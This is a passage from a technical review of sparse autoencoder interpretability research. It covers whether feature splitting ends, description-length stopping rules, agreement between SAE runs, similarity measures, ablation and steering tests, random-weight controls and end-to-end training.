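Dorrell checked the condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. He ran about 65,000 OpenWebText tokens through it. Among the 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs broke the condition. He also found no violation in sets of up to 100 latents, though he searched only around the 25 latents that came closest to failing.

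The same SAE did break the condition on text unlike its training data. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that it is active whenever a latent for words like "as" and "like" is, so the second latent becomes a special case of the first. In computer code, a latent for stray spaces fires on all indentation, while a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary prose fires only on nested indentation. English Wikipedia, which is closer to the training text, produced no violating pairs.

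These results fit the theory, but the test is easy to pass. For example, if a latent fires on one token in 200, always at about the same strength, its average over all tokens is 0.5 per cent of that strength. If its direction is at right angles to that of "dog", it passes as long as it fires once at that average strength without "dog". A single token can therefore hide an almost perfect hierarchy. The violations on French and code also show that the same pair of latents, in the same network and SAE, can be a hierarchy on one kind of text and not on another.

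### One latent for every ray

The condition on pairs concerns the latents a dictionary already has. Whether splitting ever stops depends on when adding another latent would improve the dictionary. As shown earlier for the unlimited dictionary, the L1 penalty is smaller for one latent pointing straight at a data point than for several combined. If latents are plentiful, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore never uses two at once, and it can have one latent for every data point.

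An SAE may need fewer latents than there are data points, because data points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a straight line that starts at the SAE's offset b. If b is at the origin, (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie on the same ray, so one latent can reconstruct both, with strengths of 5 and 10, but (4, 3) needs another latent. When the penalty is small, the best b is the geometric median of the data, the position with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. Two latents are always enough for a quantity that varies along a single line.

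So splitting can end early if the network's activations lie on a few rays. But the rays need not be the network's features. In the example of the coloured shapes, the nine combinations give nine rays, although the network has only six features. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. A network with 1,000 features that are active three at a time, always at the same strength, would produce more than 166 million rays. If the strengths varied, the number of rays would have no limit. The ideal L1 dictionary therefore ends as a list of the states the network has been in, even when those states are combinations of a much smaller number of features.

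### The stopping condition

Dorrell also found a test for whether one more latent would help. He writes the loss as the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the strengths, so his λ is half the penalty weight in the formula for SAE training given earlier. Suppose the dictionary's reconstruction of a data point leaves a residual, or remaining error, of length R. A new latent that points along this residual and has strength a changes the loss on that data point by

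a² − 2a(R − λ)

If R is greater than λ, a small positive a lowers the loss, and the best choice of a lowers it by (R − λ)². If R is at most λ, the penalty on the new latent outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. Splitting therefore ends when no data point has a residual longer than λ. Dorrell proves that a locally optimal dictionary that meets this condition is also the best possible one, however many more latents are available.

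The test is hard to meet because an L1 penalty weakens every active latent, leaving an error of λ along its direction. Two perpendicular latents that are active together therefore leave a residual of about 1.41λ, which exceeds the limit of λ, so a third latent between them would help. Dalili and Mahdavi use the same shortfall in their proof that extra directions lower the loss for multidimensional features. They also show that spare latents that copy existing directions are unstable, because turning a copy by even a tiny angle lowers the loss. The residual falls to λ only when one latent points exactly along the data point's ray. Data points within a distance λ of b need no latent, but each ray containing a data point farther away needs its own.

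The length of the list therefore depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, and on the data, since recording more text adds more rays. The network determines which activations a given text produces, but a list of its primitives should not grow just because someone has run more text through it.

The GPT-2 SAE is far from its end point. Dorrell estimates that its λ is about 2.3 for a typical token. A rough calculation from his other figures gives a typical residual length of about 28, or twelve times λ. Some of this error may come from an imperfect encoder, but there is still plenty of room for more latents to lower the loss.

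### Why real dictionaries might stop sooner

Dorrell's results apply only to ideal dictionaries with an L1 penalty, where each data point gets the best possible strengths. An ordinary SAE has to compute the strengths with a simple encoder, which will have trouble activating one latent without another that points in almost the same direction. The encoder might therefore make an SAE stop splitting long before it reached one latent per ray. The condition on pairs is also necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient. Finally, the results do not cover SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, since these have no penalty on strength.

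*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It reports a small experiment on networks with 64 hidden neurons that learned three simple tasks, which put a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty weight of at least 0.1, the count of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew, but with a weight of 0.01 it kept rising. With a weight of 10, the features disappeared.

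The paper takes the levelling off as a sign that the count reflects the network's own structure. This is reasonable for a toy network whose tasks limit the count. In a language model, however, nobody knows the limit. If the count levelled off at one penalty and rose at another, a researcher would need some other reason to trust the first result. The paper warns that the absolute counts change with the SAE's settings.

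Splitting can continue even when an SAE has the correct number of units. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies SAEs whose latents come in blocks, much like the groups that Dalili and Mahdavi used to represent whole subspaces. The artificial data had a definite list of 128 independent features, but training failed to recover it. Some features split among several blocks even when the SAE had exactly 128 blocks, and using 256 or 512 did not help. Each input contained four features, and when the SAE could use eight blocks at a time, every feature split.

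### The case that splitting is temporary

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They consider dictionaries too small to hold all of a network's features and prove that, under certain conditions, the most common features appear first and remain as the dictionary grows. Splitting is then a stage that ends when the dictionary has enough room. Suppose a network has features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with one latent for them will learn a general pet latent. With two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, and the general latent comes back.

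Their SAEs for one of Google's embedding models followed this pattern for the first letters of words. For each of three prefixes, the table gives the share of inputs on which the general latent for "a" fired.

| Number of latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest SAE also had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". But it could use 128 latents per input, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. If so, the general latent returned more because the limit was looser than because the dictionary was larger.

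They also found that about 70 per cent of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This is evidence that not everything keeps splitting. However, they counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a match, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of about 0.71 with each of them. Some of the matches could therefore be mixtures of the original direction with others.

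The theorem is compatible with Dorrell's because it excludes his endless list. It applies only to dictionaries in which no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. Two latents on neighbouring rays nearly cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so a dictionary with a latent for every ray would not qualify. The theorem also does not show what happens once a dictionary has more latents than the network has features. In the experiments, the larger SAEs kept adding narrow latents up to the largest size tried.

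### Description length as a stopping rule

Another way to end splitting is to charge for the length of the list as well as for the active latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the SAE that allows someone to send the network's activations in the fewest bits, at a fixed level of accuracy. This is an application of the minimum description length principle, a formal version of the advice to prefer the simpler of two equally good explanations. If L0 latents are active out of D, and B bits are needed for each strength, the message for one token takes at most about

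L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

A larger dictionary may need fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits if each active latent's strength takes 7 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would need 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the bits for the latent's strength by the bits for identifying it. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

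This comparison depends on counting every possible text. A dictionary with one latent for each of a billion recorded activation vectors would need only about 37 bits per vector. To rule out such a dictionary, one must either count the bits needed to send it, which the figures above omit, or require it to work on new text.

The rule gives a definite answer about when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose that features A and B each occur in 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both. If a latent fires with probability p, reporting whether it is on takes an average of

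H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The table ignores the strengths and compares the two dictionaries.

| A and B occur together in | Average active latents, two-latent list | Average active latents, three-latent list | Bits, two-latent list | Bits, three-latent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

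Sparsity favours the three-latent list in both cases, but description length favours it only when A and B occur together in more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs. A dictionary chosen by description length would keep "blue" and "square" separate if colours and shapes varied independently, but would add a "blue square" latent if most blue things were square.

Description length can also favour hierarchies, which an L1 penalty rules out. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Encoding birds and other animals with separate latents takes 0.573 bits. Encoding whether there is an animal, and then whether it is a bird only if there is one, takes 0.569 bits. The saving is tiny here, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical message is always shorter.

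### The network's units or the analyst's summary

The shortest description depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network, so we can't assume it is the network's own list. In the example of A and B, the two lists need different numbers of bits only because the message reports each latent separately. A code that used information about which latents occur together would need the same number of bits for both lists, 0.938 in the first case and 0.680 in the second. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate reports because they want people to be able to understand each latent by itself. That is a good reason when the dictionary is for human readers, but it may not apply to the network itself.

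The result also depends on the text. If A and B were independent in one collection but usually occurred together in another, switching to the second would make the rule add a latent for the combination, even though the network had not changed. Whether a concept is primitive in Fodor's sense is not supposed to depend on which of a person's thoughts are sampled.

Some evidence suggests that short descriptions pick out real structure. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite earlier experiments on artificial data, where a change in a similar measure showed which dictionary size had the correct number of features. They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The narrowest learned small fragments or blurs, and the widest learned whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which are sensible parts because people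 write digits in strokes. But these SAEs were trained directly on the images, with no other network involved, so the strokes are parts of handwriting. Applied to a language model, the rule might likewise recover regularities in the text the model reads. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not guarantee that the features an SAE finds are the "true" ones.

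## Whether separate dictionaries agree on the features

If a network has a definite list of features and SAEs can find it, two SAEs trained separately on the same activations should find the same list. The fairest test is to change only the SAE's random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. Researchers have also compared dictionaries of different sizes and dictionaries for different networks, but these could disagree even if each network had a definite list. The conjecture of a finest set implies that small and large dictionaries will differ, and two networks could have different features.

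### Two runs on the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. Because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity across pairs. They did this for the decoder directions and again for the encoder vectors, which determine when latents fire. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents.

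They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the other runs, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. So some latents appear reliably across runs, while others appear in only one. The latents that fired most often usually appeared reliably.

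The unshared latents are harder to interpret on average, but many make sense. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. Its partner in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and seems to respond to fragments of words. This example shows that a single run can miss an interpretable latent, but it is not typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose it to show the contrast between the two latents.

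Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, agreement was 30 per cent. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than among those that keep only the k largest activations.

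### Why the figures differ so much

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on another part of Pythia-160M and measured the average similarity of decoder directions after the best one-to-one pairing. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations scored 0.80. By a rough calculation, two sets of random directions would score about 0.15.

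The 0.80 is the average similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that the runs had in common. Song and colleagues also report that about 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. This is far more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the threshold is lower and applies only to decoder directions. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size and chose the settings that gave the most agreement for each design.

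The two studies conflict on which design produces the most agreement. Song and colleagues found the most in SAEs that keep the k largest activations, though their choice of settings may explain the difference. Both studies found that common latents are more stable than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Pairs with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of the two latents in a pair were, the pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar averaged 1.7.

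Agreement between SAEs also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on samples of different sizes and compared them with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. With 5 million vectors, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched those of the 500-million-vector SAE, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. Yet even the SAE trained on 5 million vectors preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so an SAE can do well on this measure without having reproducible latents.

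### What counts as the same feature

Most of these figures depend on how similar the latents' directions are. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three measures, each of which is 1 for a perfect match:

- Direction: the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions.
- Activation: how closely the latents' strengths rise and fall together. For strengths h and k, it is E[hk]/√(E[h²]E[k²]), where E is the average over inputs.
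- Effect: how similarly the network's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

Even when the reconstruction is perfect, two latents can have a similarity of 1 by direction and 0 by activation, or the reverse. Suppose that every activation vector is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is a positive number that varies. One latent fires with strength z when z is at most 2, and another fires with strength z when z is above 2. Both have direction g, so their direction similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose instead that every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has direction g₁, the other has direction g₂, and both always fire with strength z. Their activation similarity is 1 and their direction similarity is 0.

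An ordinary encoder can produce the second pair but cannot produce the first exactly, because ReLU(wz + b) cannot rise with z and then drop back to zero.

Latents with similar directions can also have different effects on the network's output. Suppose two latents have directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.98, but if the rest of the network responds only to v, the latents push the output in opposite directions. When the rest of the network is linear, the effect similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine of the two directions after the network transforms them. Two latents that never fire together then have an effect similarity of 0, even if their directions are identical.

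The choice of similarity measure can greatly change the result. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. About 1 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another run with a similarity of at least 0.7 when compared by direction, and about 30 per cent did when compared by activation. The threshold exaggerates the difference, since the average similarities after one-to-one pairing were 0.41 by direction and 0.57 by activation. Activation similarity also has a higher baseline. The latents fire on a quarter of tokens on average, and two unrelated latents that fired that often at constant strength would have a similarity of 0.25.

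### A split as a division of weight

One-to-one pairing is also unsuitable for splitting, because a broad latent can correspond to several narrow ones. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another. Each latent's weight is its average squared strength as a share of the dictionary's total. The method moves the weights of one dictionary onto those of the other, and a latent can divide its weight among several counterparts. Each unit of weight moved between two latents adds 2(1 − ρ) to a total that the method minimizes, where ρ is their activation similarity.

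Suppose a base64 latent splits into one latent for letters and one for digits. Both keep the old latent's direction, and each fires on its own tokens exactly as the old one did. If letters account for 64 per cent of the old latent's total squared activation and digits for 36 per cent, the new latents' activation similarities to the old one are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. A researcher using a matching threshold of 0.7 would conclude that the letter latent was the old base64 latent and the digit latent was new. If the old latent split into four equal parts, each would have a similarity of 0.5, and the old latent would seem to have disappeared, although the four parts together do exactly what it did.

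This calculation includes only the old latent and its parts. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so real divisions are less tidy. For example, two of the TinyStories-1M SAEs each have a latent that responds mainly to words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 99 per cent of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 55 per cent of the second latent's weight. Neither "the same feature" nor "different features" describes this pair well.

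Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, with five SAEs at each of two sizes. In these three models, between 2 and 16 very active latents carry half of the total weight but account for only 16 to 29 per cent of the transport cost between runs. These latents often respond to punctuation and common function words. The weakest latents, which carry a tenth of the weight, account for 28 to 40 per cent of the transport cost. Disagreement relative to weight is therefore greatest among latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

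The results for Pythia are less reliable than the others. The method includes a smoothing term that spreads weight across latents, and when comparing a Pythia SAE with itself, it assigned less than 30 per cent of the weight to the same latent. Suvorikova and colleagues did not measure effects on the output in any of the four models, so their experiments can't show whether latents that differ between runs still affect the output in the same way.

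### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares two SAEs for a transformer trained on molecules, one with twice as many latents as the other. In the first layer, more than 80 per cent of the smaller SAE's latents have a counterpart in the larger one with a similarity above 0.9. In deeper layers, the share drops to between 55 and 65 per cent, although the average similarity is still about 0.90.

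This is a good deal of agreement, and it fits with Peng and colleagues' finding that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. But it covers only whether the smaller dictionary's latents reappear in the larger one. The larger dictionary has twice as many latents, so at least half of them have no one-to-one match in the smaller one. The stitching experiments on GPT-2 showed that such latents can carry new information as well as recombine old directions. To tell how much of the disagreement comes from size, we would also need to know how well two SAEs of the same size agree.

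### Dictionaries for different networks

In an early comparison between networks, Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers with the same design and data but different seeds, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. Directions in one network have no fixed counterparts in the other, so they compared how the latents fired on the same text. The median correlation between a latent in the first SAE and the closest latent in the second was 0.72. For the networks' neurons it was 0.46, although each neuron had only 512 candidates to match, compared with 4,096 for each latent.

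The latents' effects on the output matched less well than their activations. The two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, the activation correlation was 0.98 and the correlation between effects was negative. Both latents in this pair fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows.

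This seems to be because the full stop is the only token that either latent makes much more likely. The correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so thousands of small, apparently random effects on unlikely tokens outweigh the large effect on the full stop. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, latents that fired together also tended to help predict the same tokens. This makes the agreement between the networks more convincing, but it also shows that "effect on the output" can mean more than one thing.

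Latents may lack a close match because the networks differ or because the two SAEs split the same features differently. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changed both the network and the SAE. Ghosh and colleagues cite a later study by Lan and colleagues, which found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models.

### Why runs might disagree about a definite list

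*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs trained with different seeds. It concludes that the runs find "different but equally valid decompositions". Low agreement does not show that the decompositions are equally valid, because the runs could also disagree if some or all of them were poor.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random sample of the data will approach one trained on all of it under four conditions. The two SAEs must have the same objective, the sample must represent the data well enough, training must approach the best dictionary, and every best dictionary must contain the same latents. Two runs that differ only in their seeds have the same objective and the same data. So if they disagree, either training has not reached the best dictionary or several different dictionaries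 are equally good. Only the second possibility would be evidence against a definite set of primitive concepts, and even then the dictionaries might be equally good only according to the SAE's objective.

At least some of the disagreement comes from training. Paulo and Belrose point out that an SAE's loss has many local optima, where no small change lowers the loss although a better dictionary exists. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best feature strengths separately for each input. Dictionaries from different seeds were then 17.6 per cent more consistent than the average for six SAE designs, which suggests that the simple encoder causes some of the disagreement.

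Runs can also disagree even when they have found the right features. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average similarity between the known features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents could learn different directions in different runs. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. When some groups of features were more common than others, the SAEs gave the common groups more than their share of latents. An SAE for a language model may therefore have too many latents for common topics and too few for rare ones. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 per cent is thus compatible with a definite list of features.

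The runs may instead agree on subspaces but not on directions within them. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that latents that change with the seed lie in subspaces that stay the same. We would expect this if some features have several dimensions, but probably not if those features are all as simple as the weekday circle. If two runs each placed four evenly spaced latents on a circle, every latent would be within 45 degrees of one in the other run. Their similarity would be at least 0.71, which passes the usual threshold. In six dimensions, with two opposite latents along each axis, a latent's closest match could have a similarity of only 0.41. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, so they may matter less to the network than we would expect from their number.

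### Why runs might agree on the wrong list

Separate dictionaries can also agree on latents that are not the network's features. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, every perfectly trained SAE with nine latents would find the same nine combinations, although the network has only six features.

*Sparse but Wrong* gives a less extreme example from toy models. When one feature tends to occur with others, their latents each include a little of its direction. When it tends to be absent when the others are present, their latents include a little of the opposite direction, and when there is no correlation, nothing is mixed in. This error depends on the data, so separate runs on the same data would presumably repeat it.

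Starting SAEs from the same seed can make their latents agree. One study used a public collection of SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, and found that they corresponded well. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the collection's creators that all its SAEs had started from the same seed, and they think the result probably depends on this.

A stricter test would vary the SAE's design as well as its seed. If an SAE with an L1 penalty, one that keeps the k largest activations and one chosen for its short description length all found the same latents, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to any one method. All three would still represent activations as sparse combinations of fixed directions, so they could all make the same mistake if the network's representations don't have that form.

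## Which units the network itself uses

Separate SAEs can agree on a latent that the network doesn't use. A standard SAE is trained only to reconstruct one layer's activations, and its squared error penalizes mistakes of the same size equally, whether later layers respond strongly to the affected part of the activation vector or ignore it. A latent may therefore describe a pattern in the text that is present in the activations but plays no role in the network's computation. To test whether the network uses a latent, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output.

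### Ablation and steering

In ablation, researchers remove a latent's contribution from the activation vector, run the rest of the network and compare the output with the original. In steering, they add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation vector. If removing a latent for Arabic script makes Arabic words less likely, and adding its direction makes them more likely, later layers respond to that direction. Cunningham and colleagues found that the output was more sensitive to changes along SAE latents than along principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

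Steering with a direction can change the output even if the direction is not a basic unit. If the features for "blue" and "square" again have directions u and v, steering with strength 4 along the direction halfway between them adds 2.83 of each. The network may well start writing about blue squares because u and v each have their own effect. Steering can also work with a direction that matches a feature poorly. If d = 0.6u + 0.8w, and later layers ignore w, then adding 5d has the same effect as adding 3u.

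Ablation can also miss units that the network uses. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If two components cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one would. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) calls ablations "not truly causal" because of such interactions between components.

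In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a successful intervention depends on what an SAE has learned. As controls, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B while freezing either the encoder or the decoder directions at their random starting values. A third control let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. On a benchmark of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, these controls scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

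The controls are only partly random, because training still adjusts everything that is not frozen. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a learned part of length 0.6, like d in the example above, which may be enough for steering. Shi and colleagues add that all the scores were close to 0.5 in the other two layers tested, one of them in Llama-3-8B, so the comparison is uninformative there. Still, a good score on this benchmark is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's units.

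A stricter intervention does distinguish trained directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues describe, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They tested whether editing only a few latents could reproduce the effect of replacing the whole activation with one from a different sentence. SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than trained ones. But this tests whether a few latents are enough to control the behaviour, and combined latents could control it as well as basic ones.

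### The missing test of split latents

Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in this task. Their SAE spread a single yes-or-no property, whether the name to be completed comes first or second in the sentence, over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences. The sets hardly overlapped, and the sentences within each set had nothing obvious in common.

The ten latents could reflect distinctions that GPT-2 makes, or they could be a product of the SAE's objective. Makelov and colleagues showed that the second is possible, using artificial 100-dimensional data scattered around two centres. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. The extra latents help reconstruct the random scatter around the centres, and they would do so even if a network reading the data only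 had to identify the nearer centre.

Deciding between the explanations would require showing that the split latents have different causal roles. Shi and colleagues found no study that shows this for the ten latents. Ablating them one by one would not be enough. For example, two split latents might have directions c + e and c − e, where c is the component they share. Ablating either one would also remove c, so both ablations could change the network's output even if e had no effect on it.

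A better test would replace one latent with the other at the same strength, on the inputs where the first one fires. This changes only e. If the output stays the same, the network does not use the difference between the two latents on those inputs. The latents for "the" lead to different next-word predictions, which is some evidence that the one-layer transformer uses such differences, but this does not show whether e is part of a single feature or a separate feature added to c.

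### Networks with random weights

Another way to separate the effects of the text from those of the network is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

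The interpretability score was how accurately a language model could judge, from its own description of a latent, whether the latent fired on marked tokens in a passage. For the larger Pythia models, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random. They dropped almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which removed even the token's identity.

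Bricken and colleagues had earlier tested random weights in their one-layer transformer and reached a more favourable conclusion. Many latents in the random network responded to single tokens, but interpretability scores clearly separated it from the trained one. The two studies partly agree, because Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

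Latents from the trained and random models also differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

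Random weights can produce interpretable latents because they preserve structure already in the input. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This is still a sparse sum with the same strengths z, but along new directions, so an SAE can recover properties of the text that the network did not compute. The division of base64 into letters and digits might also appear in a random network, since it depends mainly on the current token.

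Chess provides a clearer contrast, because a list of moves does not directly state where the pieces are. Karvonen and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, used SAE latents to reconstruct the board from a transformer trained on lists of moves. The best SAEs scored 0.85, while SAEs for a transformer of the same design with random weights scored 0.01. So SAEs do find things that a network has learned. But the network might represent a property without using it, and comparing trained with random weights cannot rule this out.

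### Training SAEs on the network's output

One remedy is to include the network's output in the SAE's objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the network, ran the remaining layers and compared the predictions with the original ones. Their end-to-end SAE minimises

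L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f(x)‖₁

where y is the network's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction from the reconstruction, and KL measures the difference between the two. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with weight φ. The network's own weights stay fixed. Nothing in this loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing parts of the activation that do not affect the prediction.

When given the reconstruction, a network might reach the same prediction through different computations in its later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version of the SAE that must also reproduce those layers' activations. They compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, each starting with 46,080 latents, that worsened the network's predictions by similar amounts.

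| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the same layer (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | about 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | about 0.145 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | about 0.125 |

Both new versions needed fewer latents, and the one that also reproduced later activations was at least as interpretable as the ordinary SAE. Their latents also pointed in more distinct directions. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower with training on the output alone and 0.04 lower with the combined objective. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign of less splitting, because split latents tend to have similar directions. The evidence is indirect because they did not match latents across dictionaries of different sizes to see which had split.

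Shi and colleagues single out a more telling example from the same study, the direction along which the activations varied most. After the first position in the text, replacing the value along this direction with one from another input had no noticeable effect on the output. The ordinary SAE had 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE had two. In this case, most of the ordinary SAE's divisions described variation that the network hardly used.

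End-to-end training discourages latents for differences that the network ignores, but it would not prevent every kind of splitting. It can still favour latents that combine features the network uses separately. For example, merging "blue" and "square" into one latent lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or, therefore, the network's prediction. Absorption also lowers the penalty while leaving both unchanged.

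SAEs trained on the output alone also learned quite different latents with different seeds, whereas the other two versions learned similar ones each time. Their reconstructions, unlike those of the other two versions, led to very different activations in later layers. Apparently, many sets of directions can make the network produce the right output, including sets that it does not normally use. Requiring the later activations to match largely solved this problem, but it again rewarded the SAE for capturing details that may not matter to the output.

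Gurnee and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, define directions by their effects instead of using an autoencoder. For each token in a language model's vocabulary, they calculate how small changes to a layer's activations affect the chance of producing that token now or later, then average this over many texts to get one vector per token. Sparse combinations of 16 of these vectors captured only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of the vectors for various concepts. Yet replacing this part of one concept's vector with the same part of another's put the second concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest of the vector was replaced instead.

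So a small part of an activation can have most of the effect, which is another reason not to judge importance by reconstruction error. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. The method also cannot show how many units a network has, because it produces one vector per token by definition.

### Decomposing the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and the weights are what carry it out. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore divide the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

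W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

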